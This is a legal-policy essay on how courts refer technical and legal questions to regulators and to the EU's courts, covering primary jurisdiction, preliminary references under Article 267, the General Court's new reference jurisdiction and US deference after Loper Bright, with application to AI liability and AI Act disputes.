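The best-documented recent failure involved menthol cigarettes. In *Reeves v. 7-Eleven, Inc.*, two customers sued the retailer in November 2022, saying that it had not disclosed the particular dangers of these cigarettes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already proposed to ban them, and both sides asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to wait for the FDA to finish. The court stayed the case on 9 February 2023, when the FDA expected to finish by August. The FDA missed that date, then the end of 2023, then March 2024, and then listed the deadline as "To Be Determined". The court lifted the stay in 2024, after at least fourteen months. A nearly identical case in Florida, brought by the same lawyers against another retailer, remained on hold.

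The court in *Reeves* was waiting for the FDA to issue a general rule, and nobody had put a specific question to the agency. The judge eventually observed that a ban would not settle whether shops had misled customers before the ban took effect, so the months of waiting might not have helped even if the FDA had met its deadline.

Courts also waited for the FDA to decide what "natural" means on food labels. In *Kane v. Chobani*, a lawsuit about yogurt, a federal appeals court ordered a stay in 2016 because the FDA had begun to consider the term. According to the law firm Hunton, the judges called an answer "apparently imminent" but let the trial court shorten the stay if that proved "illusory". Years later, the FDA had still not defined the word.

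The FCC has also been slow. In June 2015, weeks before trial in *Great Lakes Communication Corporation v. AT&T Corporation*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa referred parts of the two telephone companies' billing dispute to the FCC. The FCC had still not ruled in October 2018, when one of the companies asked the judge to take the questions back. The judge refused the next month, finding little support in earlier cases for withdrawing a question that a regulator was actively considering. The judge also noted that the company had itself delayed the start of the FCC's review by challenging the referral.

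Some judges have refused to wait. In the 1995 case in which Pratt listed the four factors, the dispute was over whether a customer had paid its telephone bills on time. The parties estimated that the FCC would take two to five years, and Pratt held that even a two-year delay outweighed any benefit of referring such a simple question. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, decided how to classify internet telephone services without waiting for the FCC, because the FCC had declined to give guidance for "well over a decade". No referral was pending in that case, so that period reflects the FCC's general silence rather than the time it took to respond to a court.

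These are all litigated cases, and published decisions probably overstate the usual delay because parties have little reason to complain to a judge about a regulator that answered promptly. The cases show that waits of several years happen, but not how often.

They are also an imperfect guide to AI. The FDA was writing a rule for a whole industry under political pressure, whereas testing one model's safeguards is a much smaller job. But cigarettes change little in two years, while a developer may replace the disputed model several times in that period. A slow answer could describe a model nobody uses any more, although it would still matter for damages.

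### How national courts can ask the European Commission

EU competition law gives courts a more direct route. Under Article 15 of Regulation 1/2003, a national judge hearing a competition case can ask the European Commission for information it holds or for an opinion on how the rules apply, so neither party has to begin a separate proceeding. The Commission can also submit observations as an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), someone who offers information or arguments without being a party.

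Under its notice on cooperation with national courts, the Commission aims to supply information within one month and give an opinion within four. It does not hear the parties first or comment on who should win. The opinion does not bind the judge, who can make a preliminary reference to the EU's courts if the case needs a binding answer on EU law.

Judges seldom use the power to ask the Commission for an opinion. The Commission has given a few dozen at most to the courts of all the member states since the regulation took effect in 2004. Short response targets are easier to meet when there are few requests, so the system's design is a better guide for AI regulation than its record. If many courts wanted an AI regulator's opinions, the regulator would need staff to prepare them.

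France has added a useful limit on how long a case can wait for the Commission's opinion. Under *Article R490-6 of the French Commercial Code*, in French Business Law's unofficial translation, the decision to request an opinion stays the case until the opinion arrives or a time limit set by the judge runs out. Before making that decision, the judge tells the parties about the planned request and invites their comments. The decision cannot be appealed. The court's registry sends the request, and the parties can comment on the opinion when it arrives.

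The French ban on appeals is important because it avoids fights like the one in the Iowa dispute. There, the company that opposed the referral asked the judge to reconsider, then appealed, then sought an order from a higher court, all before the FCC had begun its work. But the ban also leaves a party with no immediate remedy against a pointless request.

The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models have no equivalent of Article 15. If the hospital in the opening example sued in Germany, the judge could still write to the AI Office, because the EU treaties require EU institutions and national authorities to assist each other. But the judge would have no target date for a reply, and the Office might be reluctant to share information it had obtained from the developer in confidence.

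### Whether referral is worth the wait

The argument for uniform standards is stronger for AI than for many other products because one model serves users everywhere. If courts in ten states each decide whether a model's safeguards were reasonable, the developer may face ten standards and will probably have to meet the strictest. A regulator can set one standard and can consult hospitals, security researchers and others who are not parties to the lawsuits.

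*Primary Jurisdiction and the Limits of Measurement in Mass Litigation* (2020) adds that claimants' lawyers can now easily get sophisticated laboratory results on consumer products before they sue. They use the results to obtain larger settlements, in effect running a private system of quality control. Companies then carry the burdens of regulation without the benefits of uniform rules, expert decision-makers and public consultation. Referral returns the question to a regulator.

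Testing a chatbot may be even easier, since a law firm with an ordinary account can send it thousands of prompts and keep the worst replies. This proves that the chatbot can give bad replies but is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get them. A regulator with access to the developer's logs could estimate the rate. The argument for referral is weaker where no regulator has a standard or plans to write one, because referral then removes the only quality control. The article's case also rests on economic theory rather than a measured improvement in products.

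Defendants have a reason to like referral, since they can usually keep selling the product while they wait. In the telephone case that Pratt decided, AT&T asked for a referral before it had answered the complaint. It called the issues "delicate" and "complex" but did not identify any. Hunton advised food companies to consider seeking a stay in lawsuits over the word "natural". In *Reeves*, 7-Eleven first relied on the FDA's deadlines and then, when the FDA kept missing them, argued that the timeline was irrelevant to the stay. None of this proves bad faith, and referral doesn't always favour the defendant. The claimants in *Reeves* had agreed to the stay, and those in *Kane* were better off with a stay than with the dismissal the trial judge had ordered.

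A court can also end up referring a question to one of the parties in the dispute. Santaguida describes a lawsuit over roads in Utah in which the judge referred the central question to the federal land agency, even though the agency was opposing the counties that had built the roads. A court could likewise refer a question to an AI regulator that a company is suing, or that is already investigating the company. In either case, the judge should look for an independent expert.

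Justice Young makes the most fundamental objection. If the regulator's answer does not bind the court, he argues, uniformity is "a largely illusory benefit", and the parties spend considerable time and money to obtain what is really an amicus brief. If the answer binds the court, or judges simply approve it, the arrangement may violate the separation of powers and the right to a jury. He suggests that courts invite regulators to file amicus briefs, and that Texas consider restoring the doctrine's original form or abandoning it. Only one other justice joined his opinion, so the law did not change.

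An amicus brief would be enough when the regulator already knows the answer or only has to explain its rules. It is less suitable when answering requires new work, such as testing a model for several weeks, or when the parties should be able to question the method. Young's dilemma is less severe for facts than for law. His opinion quotes a rule from the time of *Abilene* that gave the Interstate Commerce Commission's findings of fact "prima facie effect" in court, meaning they stood unless someone disproved them. In 1915, in *Meeker v. Lehigh Valley Railroad*, the Supreme Court held that this rule did not violate the right to a jury.

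### The doctrine in AI cases

Primary jurisdiction has hardly figured in AI litigation so far. In the nearest recent case, a federal judge in California refused in April 2026 to pause a lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling involved a different doctrine, because the lawsuit would have been paused for related state court proceedings rather than for a regulator.

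The scarcity is unsurprising, since the United States has no general AI regulator. In Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge could not refer the question of what guardrails new models need, because no statute gives a federal agency authority over it. Referral is more realistic where an existing regulator covers the product, as with medical devices and self-driving cars. A company in those fields could try to use the doctrine by pointing to a rule that the regulator is still writing. *Reeves* gives a judge good reason to ask when the rule will be ready and whether it would settle the case.

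### Drafting a referral

A legislator can write the terms of a referral into a statute, and an American judge can put most of them in the order that stays the case. For the hospital's lawsuit, an order might read:

> The court asks the regulator in what share of attempts a person without hacking experience could have used the version of the model on sale on 1 March to enter a network like the hospital's. The regulator has four months from the day the court sends this question. The court may extend that period once, by two months, if the regulator explains what work remains. The stay ends when the answer arrives or the time runs out. If there is no answer, the court will decide on the parties' expert evidence. The regulator's findings of fact stand unless a party shows that they are wrong, but the court decides what the law requires.

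The court should ask a question that tests or records can answer, not whether the safeguards were "reasonable". It should write the question down and send it to the regulator itself. In the Iowa dispute, the companies were still arguing three years later about which issues the judge had referred. The court should also order the developer to preserve the disputed version of the model and its logs so that the regulator can examine them.

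A four-month deadline matches the Commission's target for competition opinions and should be long enough to test one model, though no AI regulator has tried this for a court. The deadline needs a clear starting date and scope. The two companies in Iowa disagreed about whether a five-month statutory limit applied to the FCC, and the FCC never ruled on the point. A court that cannot give a regulator orders can still limit the length of its own stay, which has much the same practical effect.

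What happens if the regulator doesn't answer in time matters most, and the judge should set this default at the start. The Iowa judge doubted that he could withdraw a question once the regulator had taken it up, but he quoted an earlier federal appeals decision suggesting that a court could reserve that power in the referral. Ending the stay is a better default than ruling for either side, because a party that would win if the regulator didn't answer has a reason to slow it down. If the answer comes late, the court can still admit it as evidence, as long as the other side has time to respond.

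The weight of the answer should depend on how the regulator reached it. The court should give findings "prima facie" treatment only if both parties could comment and could see the test method and results, with protection for trade secrets. Without those safeguards, the court should treat the answer like any other expert report. If American legislators want the regulator's answers on questions of law to bind trial courts, they now have to say so in the statute. Under the reading of *McLaughlin* in The Regulatory Review's *Lessons for Deference From the Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (2025), courts have the main responsibility for interpretation unless Congress provides otherwise. Even an express clause would have to survive the constitutional objections that Young raises.

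## Sending a question of law from a national court to the EU's courts

If the hospital sued the developer in Germany, the judge could not count on the AI Office to help with the facts, but could ask the EU's courts what the AI Act means. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets any national court make this request, called a preliminary reference, and the EU's courts must answer if the question is admissible. Courts in 27 countries apply the Act, and without a common interpreter they would soon disagree about its meaning.

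### How a reference works

Suppose the developer argues that its model was still in testing when the criminal used it, so the Act did not apply. The German judge thinks the case depends on what "placed on the market" means. The judge writes an order that describes the facts and the national law, states the question, and explains why the answer matters. The judge then stays the case. The parties may suggest a question, but the judge decides whether to send one.

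The Court's staff translate the request. The parties, the member states and the Commission then have two months to send written observations. The Court may hold a hearing. In harder cases, an Advocate General, who is an independent member of the Court, publishes an opinion that the judges may reject. The Court then interprets the law, and the German judge applies the answer and decides who wins. Other national courts facing a similar issue must also follow the answer, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026).

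The Court works from the order it receives and does not investigate the facts of the dispute itself, so the national judge should establish the technical facts before referring the question, with help from experts or a regulator.

Most of the Court's technical knowledge in an AI case will probably come from the Commission, which may comment on every reference and also supervises the models. As with the inspections described earlier, the judges would be hearing from an interested party. Outsiders can at least check what the Commission told the judges, because the Court now publishes the written observations in these cases, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial activities*, a review of 2025.

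The procedure avoids two of the problems in the Iowa telephone dispute: doubt about whether a court can take a question back, and appeals against the referral. A national court in the EU can withdraw a reference until the Court of Justice gives notice of the date of its judgment. In *Cartesio* (2008), the Court held that a national appeal court cannot cancel a lower court's reference if the case itself remains before the lower court. Only the judge who sent the question can withdraw or change it.

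### When a court must refer

A lower court may refer a question of EU law, but a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must do so, because its mistake about that law would otherwise stand. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice held that such a court need not refer if the answer cannot affect the outcome, if the Court of Justice has already answered the question, or if the correct interpretation is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt.

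Before a national court decides that an answer is too obvious to need a referral, it must be convinced that the courts of other member states and the Court of Justice would find the answer equally obvious. Few questions about the AI Act can meet that standard while the Act is so new. For example, lawyers and the Commission already disagree about whether the Act covers agents that escape during a test.

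Judges applying the exception must assess their own certainty, which is a well-known weakness. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), a case about cleaning contracts at Italian railway stations, Advocate General Michal Bobek proposed a more objective test. A top court would have to refer a general question of interpretation if it had more than one reasonably possible answer and existing case law did not settle it. The Court kept the *CILFIT* exceptions but made them easier to apply. For example, a national court does not have to compare all the language versions of a law, although it must consider differences it knows about.

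Bobek's test is still useful to a judge who is free to choose whether to refer a question. In the earlier dispute over an image filter, it would favour referring the question of whether "adequate" means the best protection available, but not whether one company's filter meets that standard.

*Consorzio* also requires a top court that decides not to refer a question to explain which exception it relies on. That duty was the issue in *Remling* (2026), an immigration case from the Netherlands, where the highest administrative court can dismiss such appeals with abbreviated reasons. A short standard sentence saves time, but the losing party can't tell from it whether the judges considered a reference.

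The sanctions are weak when a national court wrongly fails to refer a question. A person harmed by the failure can sue the state for damages. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the conditions for such claims in two cases on 8 September 2026. In one, a Romanian court had refused to refer a question about a farmer's rejected subsidy claim. The Court held that failing to refer is never enough on its own for damages, and that the national court must also have breached another EU rule that is meant to give individuals rights. The rules on measuring farmland did not meet this condition because they existed only to protect the EU's money.

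The other case concerned employees of Air Atlantis, a Portuguese airline that was dissolved in 1993. In 2009, Portugal's Supreme Court refused to send the Court of Justice their question about the transfer of businesses. The Court of Justice held in 2015 that the Supreme Court should have referred the question. In 2026, 33 years after the employees lost their jobs, it strongly suggested that the breach was serious enough for damages, but left the final assessment to the Portuguese courts.

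The Romanian ruling could leave many people without a remedy under the AI Act. Article 86 clearly gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. But the duty to notify the Commission about a large training run exists to help the regulator. If a top court misread that duty and refused to refer the question, a person harmed by the model would probably have no claim against the state.

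### Questions about the validity of EU decisions

A national court can also ask whether an EU act is valid. It may decide for itself that the act is valid, but since *Foto-Frost* (1987) it may not declare one invalid. The case involved a Commission decision about customs duty on binoculars from East Germany. The Court reasoned that if national courts could strike down EU acts, the same act might be valid in one country and void in another. It also considered itself better placed to judge validity, because the institution that adopted the act has a right to take part in its proceedings and defend the act.

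The AI Act makes such disputes likely. Suppose a Spanish authority withdraws a recruitment tool and another country's authority objects. Under Article 81, the Commission decides whether the withdrawal was justified. If the Commission finds that it was, the other member states must restrict the tool too. A German employer using the tool could then challenge the restriction in a German court and argue that the Commission's decision was wrong. A judge who agrees must refer the question to the EU's courts and cannot ignore the decision.

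The employer may be able to keep using the tool while it waits. In *Zuckerfabrik Süderdithmarschen* (1991), the Court allowed national judges to suspend a national measure based on an EU act. The judge must have serious doubts about the act's validity and must refer the question of validity to the Court, unless it is already there. The case must also be urgent and threaten serious and irreparable damage, and the judge must take the EU's interests into account. An employer that can buy a different recruitment tool would struggle to show irreparable damage.

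The developer of the tool faces more risk than its customer. Under *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1994), a company that could without any doubt have challenged a decision directly in the EU's courts, but let the two-month deadline pass, may not challenge the decision later through a national court. TWD was a German textile company that had received unlawful state aid. The Commission addressed its decision to Germany, but the German government had sent TWD a copy and told the company it could sue.

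A developer whose product the Commission has named is in much the same position as TWD, so it should sue directly and on time. The employer's right to sue directly is far less certain, so the rule should not bar it from raising the question in Germany. The rule protects legal certainty, but it can also leave a doubtful decision in force if the developer misses the deadline and no customer wants to litigate.

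### Why a regulator cannot ask

Regulators are the bodies that most often need an interpretation of the AI Act, but they generally cannot send references because Article 267 is open only to a "court or tribunal of a Member State". To decide whether a body qualifies, the Court considers whether it is permanent, independent and established by law, whether parties are obliged to use it, and whether it hears both sides and applies legal rules.

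Greece's competition authority failed this test in *Syfait* (2005). It had asked whether GlaxoSmithKline, a drug manufacturer, could limit supplies to Greek wholesalers who were exporting its medicines to countries with higher prices. The Court of Justice refused to answer because a minister supervised the authority, its members had no special protection against dismissal, and the Commission could take a case away from it at any time. A Greek appeal court later referred the question, and the Court answered it in September 2008, more than three years after the refusal.

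In *Anesco* (2020), the Court also rejected a reference from Spain's competition authority in a case about dock workers. The authority opens investigations on its own initiative and imposes penalties, so it is not a neutral third party in a dispute. For the same reason, the Court would reject a reference from a national AI authority that investigates companies and orders products off the market.

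The authority therefore has to act on its own reading of the law and wait for someone to sue. If a company accepts the order because fighting it would cost too much, the question may never reach the EU's courts. An authority that wants an answer could choose a case against a company that can afford to litigate, and write its decision so the disputed interpretation is easy to isolate. It could also ask the AI Office, but the reply would only be the Commission's opinion.

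A regulator can also wait for an answer to a question that another court has already sent. Beckmann (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde darf Beschwerde nach Art. 77 Abs. 1 DSGVO formlos zurückstellen*, reports on a German data protection authority that put a person's complaint on hold until the Court of Justice ruled in another case. In August 2026, the administrative court in Wiesbaden held that this was not unlawful inaction, because the authority had acknowledged the complaint and reported on its status within three months.

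Waiting prevents an authority from deciding hundreds of complaints on a reading of the law that turns out to be wrong, but the wait can be long for the individual. The email in the Wiesbaden case dated from August 2022, four years before the judgment. The ruling also depends on a time limit in privacy law. The AI Act lets people complain to an authority but sets no similar deadline, so national legislators who want one will have to add it.

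A country can design an appeal board so that it is allowed to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Dorsch Consult* (1997), the Court accepted a question from a German board that reviewed public contracts. In *Banco de Santander* (2020), it rejected one from Spain's central tax tribunal, partly because the law did not protect the tribunal's members well enough against removal. A country that sets up a board to hear appeals against its AI authority should therefore keep the board separate from the authority, give members fixed terms with narrow grounds for dismissal, and make the board's decisions binding. The board could then ask about the Act's meaning at the first stage of a dispute, without the company having to go through two or three courts first.

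An appeal board at EU level could not refer questions of law to the EU's courts, because it would not belong to a member state. Appeals against its decisions would go to the General Court. Once an EU appeal board and the General Court have both examined a case, the Court of Justice hears a further appeal only if it raises an issue significant for EU law as a whole. In 2025 it let two of 36 such appeals proceed, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

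### The first questions about the AI Act

The first reference on the AI Act, C-806/24, came from a court in Sofia in November 2024. The mobile operator Yettel and a customer were disputing charges that Yettel's software had calculated automatically. The court asked 17 questions about how far a company must explain an automated decision, citing both consumer law and the right to an explanation in Article 86. A second reference, C-245/25, followed in 2025 with ten questions.

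The timing of the Sofia reference is a problem because it came after the Act entered into force in August 2024 but before the Act's first substantive rules, the bans on certain practices, applied in February 2025. Article 267 does not prevent a court from asking about a provision that does not apply yet, but the provision has to matter to the dispute because the Court of Justice refuses to answer hypothetical questions.

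Whether a newer law matters to a case depends on what the claimant wants. In *Planet49* (2019), a German consumer organisation wanted to stop a company from using a pre-ticked box to get consent for cookies. The German court had sent its questions in 2017, before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applied. The Court of Justice interpreted both the old law and the new regulation, because an order about future conduct would have to comply with the new rules. That argument is much harder to make in a dispute over an old telephone bill, which concerns past conduct. It would be stronger for a customer who wanted to stop the operator from using the software in future.

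The Sofia case also raises a question of fact that should come before most of the legal ones, which is whether the billing program only follows rules written entirely by people. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to generate outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only follows such rules. An ordinary billing program may do just that, and if so, answers about the Act would not help the judge decide the case.

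Existing privacy law may already settle part of the question. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach such a decision, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims the details are trade secrets must give them to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. If this ruling answers the national judge's question, the judge does not need to make a new reference.

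Which AI questions reach the Court first can depend on when and where disputes happen to arise. Any court in the EU can send a question, but some countries' courts send far more than others. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union received 110 requests from Italy and 42 from Bulgaria, a much smaller country that ranked fifth. An early answer in a small consumer case could affect how every developer reads the Act, even if no AI developer took part in the original dispute. The member states and the Commission can point out these wider effects in their observations, but a developer generally can't unless the national court has already admitted it to the case.

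### How long an answer takes

National courts sent 580 references to the Court of Justice in 2025. The average case took 16.7 months, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but this figure also includes appeals and direct actions. References made up 561 of the 774 cases that the Court closed, so their average cannot have been very different. If the other 213 cases had averaged anywhere from 10 to 25 months, references would have averaged between 13 and 20 months.

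References about automated decisions have taken longer. The credit-scoring case mentioned earlier, also from Wiesbaden, was lodged in October 2021 and took nearly 26 months. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* took almost three years. Both cases raised new and difficult questions, as the first references about the AI Act will.

Waiting for a ruling from the EU's courts does less harm than waiting for a regulator to test a model, because a ruling on the meaning of "placed on the market" also applies to the models that replace the disputed one. The delay mainly harms the parties. A hospital that needs compensation has to wait for it, and a company facing an order may have to comply in the meantime.

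Urgent references took 3.4 months on average. The urgent procedure covers fields such as asylum, border control and child abduction, and the Court received only four urgent requests in 2025. A dispute about an AI tool that border guards use might qualify, but one about a chatbot would not. A national court can request an expedited procedure in any field, but the Court grants it only when the case requires a quick answer. The need to clarify a new law is unlikely to be enough.

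### Moving some references to the General Court

Since October 2024, the EU has divided references between two courts to speed them up. The General Court answers questions in six fields: value added tax, excise duties, the Customs Code, the classification of goods for customs tariffs, compensation for air passengers, and trading in greenhouse gas emission allowances. The Court of Justice still answers all other questions.

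National judges send every reference to the Court of Justice, whose President decides which EU court should hear it after consulting senior colleagues. Judges therefore don't have to work out which court has jurisdiction before anyone has looked at the question.

A reference moves to the General Court only if it falls exclusively within the six fields and raises no independent question about the EU treaties, international law, general principles of EU law or the Charter of Fundamental Rights. A party's passing mention of a fundamental right is not an independent question, so it does not keep a case at the Court of Justice.

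The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Implementation of Article 50b of the Statute of the Court of Justice* (2025) lists the 66 requests that involved the six fields between October 2024 and June 2025. The General Court received 57 of them. The Court of Justice kept five of the other nine because they also involved another field. For example, an air passenger case raised a question about package holidays, and a customs classification case raised one about public health. It kept the remaining four because they raised independent questions, two of which concerned the Charter. By the time of its *Annual Report 2025*, the Court of Justice had sorted almost 100 requests and was still sending about nine in ten to the General Court.

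The General Court has created two chambers of six judges each for these cases, with an Advocate General in each. The judges specialise only in the sense that they repeatedly see the same few areas of law. Nobody chose them for their knowledge of aviation or tax accounting. The transfer therefore tests whether a court gets better or faster by concentrating on certain fields, but it provides little evidence on whether technically trained judges would do better.

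The General Court reported an average of 6.2 months for references in 2025, but it is too early to compare this fairly with 16.7 months because the average covers only 16 closed cases. Judging by the case numbers and the annual figures, the court had received about 84 references by the end of the year, so some 68 were still open. The oldest reference had arrived less than 15 months earlier, so the average could not yet include any case that needed 16 months. It did include every case that ended early, perhaps because the national court withdrew its question.

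The General Court's actual judgments have taken longer than 6.2 months:

| Case | Field | Request lodged | General Court's judgment | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gotek* | Excise duties | 8 October 2024 | 9 July 2025 | 9 |
| *D* | Air passengers | 12 February 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 11 |
| *Versãofast* | VAT | 6 December 2024 | 26 November 2025 | 12 |
| *Dyrektor Krajowej Informacji Skarbowej* | VAT | 10 December 2024 | 11 February 2026 | 14 |
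| *European Air Charter* | Air passengers | 6 December 2024 | 4 March 2026 | 15 |

These five averaged about 12 months. They are not a random sample, and their subjects are narrower than much of what the Court of Justice handles, so easier questions may explain part of the difference from 16.7 months. A gain of a few months seems plausible, but not one of ten months.

The transfer has not yet shortened the queue at the Court of Justice either. The General Court took 65 references in 2025, about a tenth of all references to the two courts. The Court of Justice still received 889 new cases of all kinds and closed 774. It attributes the low number of closed cases largely to the replacement of some of its judges in 2024.

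### The correction of October 2026

The General Court and the Court of Justice may contradict each other when they answer the same kind of question. *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-656/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) describes the review procedure the EU uses to guard against this. After the General Court answers a reference, the First Advocate General of the Court of Justice has one month to propose a review, and may do so only if there is a serious risk to the unity or consistency of EU law. The parties cannot demand a review. If the First Advocate General doesn't propose one, the answer is final. If the Court of Justice opens a review, the national court has to wait for the result.

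The Court of Justice first corrected an answer in this way on 8 October 2026. The case, T-134/25, began with a flight from Izmir to Warsaw on 25 July 2023. According to the judgment in EIUS's *Corte di giustizia UE, seconda sezione, sentenza 8 ottobre 2026* (2026), bad weather over Hungary and Romania had led air traffic controllers to delay the aircraft's previous flight, which landed 72 minutes late. Mechanics then spent two hours and eight minutes repairing a fault. The passengers reached Warsaw just over three hours late, and airlines normally owe compensation once a delay reaches three hours. One passenger sold her claim to a debt-collection company. El Derecho's *Problemas en el tráfico aéreo no bastan para denegar una indemnización* (2026) puts the claim's value at €400.

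An airline does not have to pay if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the delay. The Warsaw court asked whether the controllers' decision was such a circumstance. In January 2026, the General Court answered that it could be, whatever the reason for the decision, as long as the airline had not contributed to it. *The three key takeaways from the General Court judgment of 21 January* (2026), by the law firm Augusta Abogados, called the judgment "a genuine turning point" that gave the industry clear guidance.

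The guidance lasted less than nine months. The First Advocate General saw a serious departure from earlier rulings, and the Court of Justice agreed in C-108/26 RX. Rzeczpospolita's *Wyrok TSUE korzystny dla pasażerów. Chodzi o odszkodowania za opóźniony lot* (2026) explains that an airline must now show that the reason behind the controllers' decision was itself extraordinary, as extreme weather might be but ordinary congestion might not. Four weeks earlier, Rzeczpospolita's *Rzecznik generalny TSUE* (2026) had reported that the Advocate General's opinion reached the same conclusion.

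The Warsaw court wrote its order on 21 November 2024, and the Court of Justice received it on 12 February 2025. The General Court then took a little over 11 months, and the review added 8.5 months. The process took just under 20 months from receipt to the final answer, three months longer than the average case at the Court of Justice, and about 22.5 months from the Warsaw order. After that, the Warsaw court still had to decide whether anyone was owed €400.

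A second review was under way by then. It concerns the judgment of 11 February 2026 in the table, on when a business may deduct VAT if the invoice arrives after the service. PwC's *Deduction of input VAT if invoice is received after service* (2026) reports that the Court of Justice opened the review on 26 March. On 10 September its Advocate General concluded that the General Court's answer affected the unity and consistency of EU law. She proposed returning to the existing rule, under which a business deducts the tax for the first period in which it has received the service and holds the invoice. The early part of the review is fairly quick, since interested parties get one month to submit observations, as VATupdate's *ECJ C-167/26* (2026) shows.

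Michal Bobek, by then a former Advocate General, had doubts about the transfer before it began, and asked in a 2023 article what judicial architecture the EU was trying to build with it. The reviews give such doubts some support. The General Court gave the two disputed answers within three weeks of each other, in fields where the Court of Justice had been ruling for decades. In the flight case, the review compared the General Court's answer with judgments from 2013 and 2021. The judges departed from earlier law rather than misunderstanding how air traffic control works, and concentrating on a few fields did not prevent that departure.

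In the flight case, however, the safeguard worked. The Court of Justice found the problem without any request from the passenger's side and replaced the answer before it became final. Two reviews are also too few to show how often the General Court makes mistakes, especially since the procedure deals only with serious risks to EU law as a whole, so a wrong answer on a minor point would stand. Judging by its first two years, the transfer probably saves some months in routine cases but loses more time than that when a review is needed.

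### Whether AI references could move too

The AI Act isn't among the six fields. Adding it would require amending the Statute of the Court of Justice, which Parliament and the Council can do without changing the treaties. The argument for adding it is that there are, or soon will be, enough AI questions to justify a group of judges who know the Act well. The General Court will also hear developers' direct challenges to Commission decisions about models, so it will build up that knowledge anyway.

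However, the two tests for a transfer would probably keep many AI references at the Court of Justice. The Sofia questions combined the AI Act with consumer law, and a dispute about a recruitment tool would usually involve privacy and discrimination law too. The Court kept nine requests, five of them because of this kind of overlap. Legislators could partly solve this by transferring privacy law along with the AI Act, but privacy is itself a Charter right, so the second test would then keep more cases at the Court of Justice.

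Some questions would pass both tests, such as how to count the computation used to create artificial training data towards the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or when an outcome is "reproducible" under the ban on systems that make intimate images without consent. But if a company argued that the ban violated freedom of expression, that would be an independent question about the Charter, and the Court of Justice would have to keep it. Lawyers who preferred one court could try to add or leave out such an argument, although the national judge writes the question.

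The flight case suggests a stronger reason to wait. The First Advocate General could recognise the General Court's answer as a departure because there were earlier judgments to compare it with. VAT and customs law had decades of Court of Justice rulings before the transfer. The AI Act has hardly any case law, so an early mistake would be harder to notice, and later rulings could build on it. Legislators should let the Court of Justice answer the first general questions about the AI Act and consider moving narrow classification questions later.

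Until then, both courts may have to interpret the same words at the same time. A developer could dispute the meaning of "placed on the market" in a direct challenge to the Commission before the General Court, while a German judge hearing the hospital's lawsuit referred the same question to the Court of Justice. The Court's Statute allows the General Court to stay its case until the Court of Justice has ruled. The General Court should normally do so if only the meaning of the words remains in dispute. If other issues remain, it should use the time to examine the evidence.

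## Setting how closely United States courts review a regulator

An American company that loses before a regulator can usually sue, and the court must then decide how closely to review the regulator's decision. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets a different standard for each kind of question. Judges decide questions of law for themselves. They accept a finding of fact from a formal hearing if "substantial evidence" supports it, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could find adequate, even if the judges would have weighed it differently. They set aside a policy choice only if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means the regulator cannot give a sensible reason for it.

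How a court classifies a question can therefore decide the case. A developer will argue that its complaint is about law, while the regulator will argue that the same complaint is about fact or policy. The regulator's incentive to do this is also behind the "science charade".

### Who decides what a statute means

Courts have changed how much weight they give a regulator's reading of the statute it enforces. In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), workers at a meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for the nights they spent on call as firefighters. The Supreme Court held that the view of the official who enforced the wage law did not bind judges but deserved weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it was, and whatever else gave it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

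The Supreme Court gave regulators much more deference in *Chevron* (1984). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had decided to treat a whole factory as one source of air pollution. The Court found that Congress had not settled the point, so it accepted the EPA's reading of the law as reasonable, without asking whether it was the best one. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) counts more than 18,000 later decisions that cite the case.

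The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), a dispute about whether fishing companies had to pay for the observers they carried on some voyages. Six of the nine justices held that the APA requires judges to use their own judgment on questions of law. In their view, even an unclear statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passed it.

That is awkward for a law about AI. If Congress required a licence for "frontier models" in 2027, the regulator could apply the term to models nobody had imagined in 2027, but it could not change the term's meaning when developers changed how they train models. Under *Chevron*, it could have changed the meaning as long as the new one was reasonable.

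Courts can still give weight to a regulator's interpretation of a statute under *Skidmore*. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court said that an interpretation may be especially useful if the regulator adopted it soon after the statute was enacted and has kept to it, or if it rests on facts within the regulator's expertise. A new AI regulator should therefore publish its main interpretations early and explain the technical facts behind them. But an interpretation will lose some of its weight whenever the regulator revises it, and a regulator in a fast-moving field has to revise often.

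### One statute in two wordings

Congress can still leave a choice to the regulator if it writes the statute that way. Imagine an American AI law with this clause:

> A developer must obtain a licence before releasing a high-capability model.

Now imagine that Congress adds a sentence:

> The regulator shall define "high-capability" by rule, on the basis of tests of what models can do.

Under either version, the regulator adopts a rule that a model is "high-capability" if it completes at least 100 of 200 hacking tasks. A developer's model completes 110. The developer sues, arguing that the term covers only models that beat leading human experts, who complete 150.

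| Question | Bare term | Express grant of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| What does "high-capability" mean? | The court finds the best meaning, and the regulator's view counts only as far as it persuades | The regulator defines it, and the court checks that the definition concerns what models can do |
| Why 100 tasks and not 150? | This matters only if the court's meaning leaves a level to choose | The court checks that the regulator gave sensible reasons and answered the main objections |
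| Did the model complete 110 tasks? | The court checks that the evidence supports the finding | The court checks that the evidence supports the finding |

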